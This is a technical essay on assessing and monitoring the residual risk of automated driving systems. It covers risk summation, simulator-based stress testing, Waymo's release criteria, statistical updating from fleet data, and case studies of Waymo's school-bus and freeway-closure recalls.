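Most of this risk comes from late detection, which a team that counted only misses would overlook. If the channels miss objects independently, at the rates in the earlier 1,000-encounter test, two channels miss the same object in only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Even if every such encounter caused a severe injury, they would account for only a fifth of the risk. In the rest, at least two channels detected the vehicle, but too late.

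### Finding what drives the result

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs the risk depends on. A local analysis changes one input slightly, such as a braking threshold, and recalculates the risk. A global analysis covers the whole range of each uncertain input and estimates how much of the variation in risk comes from it.

In the blocked-lane example, the car's speed has the largest effect on the risk, which is why its speed relative to the next lane is limited. More accurate braking control would barely help. The team uses a local analysis to choose a limit that keeps the overall risk within budget. Werling and colleagues give no recalculated injury rate, so the example shows how to find a remedy but gives little evidence of how well it works.

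The team repeats the process for every hazardous event and adds up the rates. It can also compare the rates to decide what to work on next. If one event contributes 5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour and another 1 × 10⁻⁹, cutting the first by 10% prevents more than five times as many injuries as cutting the second by 90%. But a change that makes the car brake earlier for stopped vehicles may also make it brake more often when nothing is in the way, which can happen at any point in the drive. The team therefore has to recalculate the rates for both events.

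According to Werling and colleagues, the estimated risk usually falls from one round to the next but occasionally rises when real data replace an optimistic assumption.

### Does perception or planning dominate?

BMW's example assumes that the safety checks and the braking vote always work as specified, because they are simple. That assumption isn't justified for a learned planner. Planning failures matter more than perception failures in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* because of how its model works.

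The model divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is travelling above 15 m/s, and whether it is braking for a hazard. Data on human driving determine how often the car moves from one state to another. A crash can happen only while the car should be braking, and it counts as serious only above 15 m/s.

If planning is perfect and perception initially overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the chance of a serious crash in 9,100 hours is about 0.001. If perception is perfect and the planner fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour while handling hazards, the chance is 0.012. These figures differ by a factor of 12, although the study describes the gap as two orders of magnitude. The comparison is also not like for like, because the assumed perception failure is a probability per hazard and the assumed planning failure is a rate per hour.

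Suppose a car meets 100,000 hazards, detecting 99,990 on time and 10 late. If the planner fails once in 100,000 timely detections and once in 1,000 late ones, we would expect about one crash after timely detections and 0.01 after late ones. Late detections lead to fewer crashes because both detection and planning must fail, whereas a planning failure alone can cause a crash after a timely detection.

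This depends on the car usually recovering from a late detection. If all ten late detections caused crashes, perception would dominate the risk. The experiments that combine both failures also assume that the car always detects an overlooked hazard eventually and never crashes before it does. In fast driving between intersections, the delay averages less than a second. A network that never recognises a person lying in the road doesn't fit this model.

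Although the study uses assumed failure rates, it gives developers a good reason to test the planner separately with perfect perception and to include the planner's failures when adding up the remaining risk.

### Searching a simulator for likely failures

Random simulation is a slow way to find rare crashes. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents a more efficient version of adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm chooses the sensor errors at each moment of a simulated drive. The algorithm receives a reward for causing a crash, and a larger one if the errors that caused it were likely.

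For example, suppose position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The algorithm finds two ways to make the car crash, one with a single error of 2.5 metres and the other with five consecutive errors of 0.5 metres. If the errors are independent and all others are zero, the second sequence is e^(12.5 − 2.5) = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely. A search that looked only for crashes might report the first, and the developer would then work on a problem that hardly ever occurs.

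The method therefore needs a realistic probability model of the errors. Moss and colleagues learn one from simulated runs, using errors in the perceived scene instead of modelling every pixel. If real errors last longer than the modelled errors, the search will rank failures wrongly.

Moss and colleagues also measure how severe the crashes are, using the speed at which the vehicles meet. Suppose 18 of 20 crashes happen at 10 km/h, one at 40 and one at 60. The average is 14 km/h, but the worst tenth average 50 km/h. They include the average over the worst crashes, called the conditional value at risk, because a few severe crashes can have little effect on the overall average.

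A search designed to find crashes doesn't show how often they happen, even if it finds 500. To estimate a rate, the team can use importance sampling, which Werling and colleagues recommend for slow, detailed simulations. Suppose low sun affects 1% of real encounters and the team includes it in every simulated run. If 40 of 100,000 runs end in a crash, low sun contributes 0.01 × 40/100,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per real encounter.

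Moss and colleagues tested fairly simple driver models, mostly in a two-dimensional simulator. Their results support the search method but provide little evidence about how a commercial driving system would perform.

### What makes a simulator credible

Small errors in a simulator can make a crash look like a near miss. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 7 m/s² from 15 m/s and stops one metre short of an obstacle. If the real car brakes at only 6.5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 6 km/h.

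The basic check is to run the same situations on a test track and in the simulator. Werling and colleagues compare the simple model with the actual vehicle in some of their simulated encounters, which they call back-to-back testing. They can also run the real driving software in a virtual environment and feed it the errors found in the sensor tests. This reveals software mistakes that the simple model leaves out, but takes far more computing time.

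Agreement on average isn't enough, because the risk comes from unusual cases. Suppose a crash happens only when the detection distance is at least four standard deviations below its expected value. With a normal distribution, this happens about 3 times in 100,000. With a distribution that has the same standard deviation but heavier tails (a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom), it happens about 180 times in 100,000. In 1,000 test runs, the only sign of the difference might be one or two outliers, which a team could easily dismiss as measurement errors.

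The test data also has to be new to the developers. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data, since even indirect knowledge of it could shape the design.

Regulators now require some of this evidence. UN News reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria under the UN rules of June 2026, so developers should expect to defend their simulators as well as their cars. The UN's rules on driver assistance, available through the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, also have an annex on judging the credibility of virtual tools.

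### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo decides on release using twelve criteria rather than a single sum. The criteria, set out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), combine measurements of the car's driving with checks on the company's work.

| Group | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Causes of hazards in the design, driving behaviour and operations, with a risk target for each |
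| | Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passed its tests, and the risk from those that didn't |
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance testing | Outcomes when other road users cause a conflict, compared with a reference driver |
| | Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
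| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
| | Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and on the road |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High-severity assessment | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how often new situations of this kind turn up |
| Handling of problems | Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst plausible harm |
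| | Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, with deadlines for anything above "very low" risk |
| | Field safety | The company's ability to notice new dangers and suspend the service |

The criteria deliberately overlap. Collision avoidance testing uses conflicts that someone has already thought of, and compares the car with a benchmark such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. Predicted collision risk also uses crashes and near misses from driving, and simulations of how they might have turned out. A weakness that one method misses may therefore show up in the other.

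Three groups make the decision. The owner of each method proposes targets, which a Safety Board approves before the evaluation begins, and later reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company uses the same review for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles.

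No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single bad indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative sum of risks from many different sources is "not currently achievable", so the Safety Board has to combine the results by judgement.

### What each approach can hide

BMW and Waymo seem to disagree because they are adding up different things. BMW's system has to handle only motorway traffic jams, while Waymo's has to handle whole cities. BMW's sum also covers only performance insufficiencies, so it leaves out attacks, and BMW's team deals with hardware and software faults mainly through ISO 26262's development methods. BMW therefore uses judgement too, though less than Waymo does.

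The best argument for BMW's approach is that a bad number is hard to dismiss. The risk from the blocked lane alone exceeded the limit for the whole system, so the team had to change the design. A committee reading twelve reports might have decided that good results elsewhere made up for the problem. The calculation also includes its assumptions, so another engineer can change one and see how the result changes.

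The total can be precise but wrong. The 95% interval for the blocked-lane result, about ±19%, covers only the randomness of the simulation. Running 100 times as many encounters would make the interval a tenth as wide but wouldn't correct any of the assumptions. The interval doesn't account for sensors failing together more often than assumed in the network, or for hazards missing from the list.

Waymo's approach is better protected against this kind of mistake because its methods don't all depend on the same model. It also covers problems an injury total leaves out, such as a car that blocks a fire engine or repeatedly runs stop signs. It probably also gives a more accurate picture of what anyone can currently do for a driverless service in a city.

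Waymo hasn't published the targets that go with the twelve criteria. If a release lowered predicted crashes by 10% but doubled the number of stranded cars, two boards could read the same reports, reach opposite decisions, and both say they had followed the procedure. Outsiders can't tell whether the targets are strict or how far, if at all, the board has departed from them. The people who check Waymo's safety case are independent of those who run the methods, but they all work for Waymo.

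BMW deserves some of the same criticism. Its published figures are illustrations, so they don't show whether the car it sells met its targets.

A developer could reasonably use both approaches by adding up the risks that share a unit, such as severe injuries per hour, and setting separate limits for the rest. The board would still need to use judgement, but it would have to give a reason for releasing a car that exceeded any of these limits.

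### Limiting harm through the terms of release

A release can start with only some cars on some roads. Favarò and colleagues describe four ways to control the remaining risk: excluding difficult conditions such as denser fog, introducing the software gradually, capping the fleet's total mileage, and deciding how to divide that mileage among cities.

The choice of city can greatly affect risk. Suppose a car is ten times as dangerous in rain as in dry weather, and it rains during 2% of driving time in one city and 20% in another. Relative to dry driving, the average risk per hour is 0.98 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 in the first city and 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 in the second. An hour of driving in the first city therefore carries less than half the risk of an hour in the second.

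A mileage cap limits how much harm a hidden flaw can do before someone finds it. It doesn't make the car any safer for a pedestrian it encounters, so it can't make a car that exceeds its hourly risk limit acceptable.

Suppose the evidence leaves a 10% chance that the car has a flaw that causes a severe injury every 100,000 hours, and a 90% chance that it causes only 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the developer releases 1,000 cars for 3,000 hours each, a flawed fleet would cause about 30 severe injuries. With a first stage of 100,000 hours, it would cause one on average. If that stage passes without a severe injury, the chance that the flaw exists falls to

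0.1 × e⁻¹ / (0.1 × e⁻¹ + 0.9 × e⁻⁰·⁰⁰⁷⁵) ≈ 4%.

After 300,000 hours without one, it falls to about 0.6%. The developer can then allow more driving at each stage. This works only because the evidence before release was already fairly good. Without that evidence, the developer would have only the 3/N bound, which after 300,000 hours is 10⁻⁵ per hour, no better than the flawed car's rate.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* cites Bishop and colleagues, who consider gradual expansion inevitable because any claim of extremely high reliability has a real chance of being wrong. The public bears part of the risk while the developer finds out whether the claim is right, which seems a good reason to publish the caps and the conditions for raising them.

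### What an outside reviewer should ask to see

Outsiders often get very little safety data. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports on Tesla's driver-supervised system, which the Netherlands approved four months earlier and has since promoted across the EU. A regulator can have good reasons to protect trade secrets, but when it withholds the data, other people have to trust its judgement as well as the company's.

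A reviewer with access should ask for:

- the acceptance criterion and every target, with the dates on which the company set or changed them, since a target chosen after the results is worth little;
- the full list of hazardous events, with an estimated rate and a range for each, including those the company accepted without safeguards;
- the few assumptions that affect the total most, the evidence for them, and the total recalculated with less favourable values;
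- comparisons of the simulator with real tests, especially where the two disagreed;
- proof that the developers had no access to the final test data;
- each criterion that the release failed or barely passed, any objections from staff, and the reasons for approving it anyway;
- the limits on mileage, places and weather, who can raise them, and what would make the company stop the cars;
- the predictions for the previous release, to compare with its crash record.

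The most useful item to request first is probably the total risk recalculated with the sensors failing together ten times as often. A company that can't say how much this changes its estimate doesn't yet know how large the remaining risk is.

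## Checking the assessment against what happens on the road

A release decision depends on predicted rates, and the released fleet soon produces evidence about whether those predictions were right. The UN regulation requires the company to collect this evidence. The company can use the evidence well only if it records more than crashes and decides beforehand which results would prove a prediction wrong.

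### What a fleet needs to record

Severe injuries are too rare to give an early warning, so the company also tracks events that usually come before them. Each kind of event tests a different part of the estimate.

| Event | What it tests | Where the record comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The chances of collision and injury | The car, the police, the other people involved |
| Near miss or late, hard braking | The chance of dangerous behaviour | The car's logs |
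| Traffic violation | The chance of dangerous behaviour | The logs if the software recognises it, otherwise fines, cameras and complaints |
| Long stop or request for help | The risk of blocked streets and overloaded staff | The operator's records |
| Ordinary encounter, such as passing a blocked lane safely | The situation rate | The car's logs |

The last row is easy to neglect, but 20 violations in 100 encounters with school buses mean something very different from 20 in 100,000.

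A car that doesn't detect its own mistake won't log it, so the company also needs reports from outside. The US regulator NHTSA opened its investigation *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) because of a crash report, which companies must file under a standing order. Its earlier investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), began with media reports. Nobody had been hit in that case, so a system that collected only crash reports would have missed the problem.

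### Revising a predicted rate

Suppose a team predicts that its car will brake dangerously late for a stopped vehicle twice in 100,000 hours, and gives this prediction as much weight as 100,000 hours of real driving. The fleet then drives 400,000 hours. The team expects 8 late stops but records 18. The updated rate is

(2 + 18) / (100,000 + 400,000) = 4 per 100,000 hours,

or twice the prediction. If the rate is steady and the events are independent, its 95% range is about 2.4 to 5.9. If late braking had used up a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, and the chance of death per event hasn't changed, it now uses 2 × 10⁻⁹. The team has to improve the braking, restrict the car or take the difference from another hazard's budget.

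The updated rate depends on how much the team trusted its prediction. If it had given the prediction the weight of 10 million hours, the updated rate would be (200 + 18) / 10.4 million, or 2.1 per 100,000 hours, and the bad result would barely change the estimate. The team should therefore also check how likely such a result would be if the prediction were right. In that case, 18 or more late stops would occur in only about one in 600 such periods.

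Events that share a cause need to be assessed separately from the rest. If 12 of the 18 late stops happened on one evening at the same roadworks, counting them as one event leaves 7, and the updated rate is 1.8. The original prediction then looks about right for ordinary driving, but the team has found a hazard that affects many cars at once.

### When to reopen a score

The team can decide in advance how many late stops would lead it to reopen the score. If it expects 8, it might set the limit at 15. If the prediction is correct, the fleet would reach that limit by chance 1.7% of the time. If the true rate were double the prediction, the fleet would still stay below the limit 37% of the time, so staying below it is only modest reassurance.

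A single event can be enough to reopen an assessment if it contradicts an assumption rather than a rate. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its cars the same day at times and places with a raised risk of such floods, and decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and when Waymo filed it in May, these interim restrictions were the only remedy. Because the car had detected the water, the score that needed revisiting was probably the one for planning.

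A score also needs review when a safeguard fails, the company changes the software or the operational design domain, or someone publishes a relevant attack.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving without a person at the wheel through January 2025. It matches the human benchmark to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations.

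Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers would have had in three categories: those with a reported injury, those with an airbag deployment, and those with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Such collisions were 96% less frequent when counting those with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% less frequent when counting those with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent, but this is weak evidence for the rarest types. If Waymo had two crashes of some type where human drivers would have had one, the difference could reflect a doubled rate or chance.

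Such comparisons have to count vehicles in crashes, not just crashes. If human drivers cover 100 million miles and have 100 crashes, each between two cars, then 200 cars have crashed, and a driver is in a crash every 500,000 miles on average. Using one crash per million miles as the benchmark would make a robotaxi look twice as dangerous as it is.

Human drivers don't report every minor crash, whereas a robotaxi company has to report most of its own. Suppose the police record 2 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.6 for robotaxis, which makes the robotaxi rate 70% lower. If 30% of the human crashes went unreported, the true human rate is 2 / 0.7 ≈ 2.9, and the robotaxi rate is 79% lower. An error in this correction couldn't account for a gap as large as the one at intersections.

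Insurance claims provide a partial check. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with data from the reinsurer Swiss Re, which worked with Waymo on the study. Per mile, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This answers part of Koopman and Widen's objection that comparing a new robotaxi with old cars favors the robotaxi. But Waymo had only two injury claims, while the benchmark predicted about 26. If the benchmark is treated as exact, two claims are compatible with a reduction anywhere from 72% to 99%.

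Neither study is independent of Waymo. Outsiders can check the crashes in NHTSA's public reports, but the mileage comes from Waymo. The benchmarks also include drunk and distracted drivers, so they don't show how the cars compare with a careful driver.

The data are also old. The 56.7 million miles are a third of what the fleet had driven by the end of 2025, and they predate Waymo's freeway rides for the public. An average over many software versions is also weak evidence about the newest one. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo still maintained that its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduces injury crashes. The older data make this plausible for injury crashes on city streets, but they don't cover cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without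 hitting anyone.

### What the data can show about deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths in 170 million miles, the 95% upper bound on their death rate would be one per 57 million miles, which is higher than the US average of one per 74 million.

To show a death rate below the US average, the fleet would need to drive about 222 million miles with no deaths, 350 million with one, or 470 million with two. A growing fleet could drive these distances. But the US average includes rural roads and fast highways, so a fair benchmark for city driving is probably lower, which would make the required distances longer.

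Serious injuries are only a rough guide to deaths, because a car could be very good at avoiding ordinary collisions and still have one rare defect that causes a crash at full speed.

### Why Tesla's record is hard to compare

Tesla has far more miles, but a person supervises FSD, so its crash rate measures the system and the driver together. Suppose the software makes a potentially fatal mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver corrects all but one in 1,000 of them. The crash rate is then one in 10 million miles, which would look excellent, but without the driver it would be a thousand times higher.

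A crash rate for supervised driving therefore can't support a claim about driverless Teslas, or a ranking against Waymo. A useful comparison would need Tesla's unsupervised miles, separated by road type, and its crashes, sorted by severity. The gaps NHTSA found in Tesla's crash data would make even the supervised rate uncertain.

### The school bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described how its cars broke this rule.

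Waymo's software had long included a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then went past. Engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction outside the usual release schedule, and by 17 November every affected car had it. Waymo knew of no collisions and of 12 related citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

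*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 documented school bus incidents in Austin, Texas, and to the school district's request that Waymo stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In one incident, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its software fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

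TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district's lawyer counted five violations after Waymo wrote about its software updates on 5 November. These violations alone don't show that the correction failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus. Nobody was hurt.

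The November correction may have worked as designed in this case and stopped the car from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait, but the wrong answer still caused the car to go. In both cases, a car passed a bus while children were boarding. An assessor should therefore measure a fix by how often this hazardous event still happens, since removing one cause leaves the others.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. NHTSA states that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the total number is confidential. It will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had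 "received no citations since March".

Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the problem had not gone away, but the cars had not necessarily got worse. Suppose there were 15 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 25 in the 36 school weeks after it. The weekly rate would have fallen from 1.7 to 0.7.

Waymo's reply is compatible with this, since most of the later incidents could have happened before April. About 20 school weeks without a citation would be good evidence of improvement, given 12 citations in seven weeks the previous autumn. But citations depend on someone noticing and reporting the car, and the first known event did not lead to one. If the cars did improve after March, the cause may have been later software changes rather than the recall remedy.

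The filings give different answers for each step of the assessment:

- **Finding the hazard.** Passing a school bus was surely on Waymo's list, since the cars were designed to stop for one. What the company missed before release was a new cause, created when a change in prediction affected an old rule about giving way. It is a reasonable inference that the tests of the August release either lacked a long enough stop behind a bus or didn't catch the failure.
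- **Scoring it.** Waymo has published no score for this event. Its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give the figures or explain how much they mattered.
- **Crediting the fix.** This step looks weakest. Waymo called the fixes sufficient less than three weeks after the last car received them.
- **Monitoring.** It found the first event quickly, but 56 days passed before every car had the correction. Nothing public shows whether Waymo's own monitoring also found the later incidents.

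Three weeks was too short, as the earlier rule for zero events shows. Twelve citations in seven weeks is 1.7 a week. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that, Waymo would have needed 3 / 0.17 ≈ 18 school weeks without a citation. The 23 days between the end of the update and the recall filing could at best show that the rate had roughly halved.

### The closed freeway lanes

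Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records two groups of events with different details.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had put operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it knew the causes.

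Waymo concluded that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. On 8 June, the Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help. It began updating the cars on 16 June, began returning them to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates on 29 June.

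In mid-November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and a fourth had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States.

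On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 such entries. Claims Journal confirms that Waymo was still working on a remedy and knew of no resulting collisions or injuries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) also puts the recall at 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871, but that was the size of the June recall, so someone probably repeated the old number.

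The other recall filed that day concerned police officers directing traffic. It followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer's signal before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped, which resembles the school bus problem. The causes may be unrelated, but an assessor could reasonably test every situation in which the car must stay stopped.

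In the freeway case, Waymo seems mainly to have failed to judge whether its fixes would work. Construction zones are an obvious hazard, and the committee acted within a day of the larger groups of events. It may have been slower after the single event of 11 April, although the filing doesn't show when Waymo learned of it. The April measures covered planned closures and apparently didn't prevent cars from driving between cones a month later. The June software addressed recognition and priorities, but cars still entered closed lanes afterwards. The public reports don't show whether the November entries had the same cause as those in May, so the June software may have fixed one defect and left another.

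Counting each car's entry separately can also make a fix look proven too soon. The June filing lists 13 entries in 37 days, or about 2.5 a week. If they were independent, Waymo would need about 12 weeks without an entry to show that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that. But the 13 entries fell on only three dates, and cars that meet the same closure with the same software will tend to make the same mistake. If there were only three independent events in those 37 days, Waymo would need about a year. Both figures are rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the period, but the November entries came less than five months after the cars returned.

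Waymo could test the car without waiting a year with every car on the freeway. It could replay the known entries in simulation and stage new closures on a test track, with cones, signs and lighting that the developers had not seen. If the car handled 300 genuinely different closures without an error, Waymo could be 95% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1% of closures like them. It could then return a few cars to the freeway before returning the rest.

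An assessor can count the benefit of keeping the cars off the freeway immediately, because it reduces the situation rate to zero. But it also sends the cars onto ordinary streets, where they meet more pedestrians, so the team has to recalculate that risk too. Suspending service near Austin's schools at pick-up and drop-off times would similarly have removed many of the encounters with buses. Neither software fix justifies a lower failure rate yet. The assessor should keep using the rate measured before each fix until that fix has been tested on new cases and then over enough driving.
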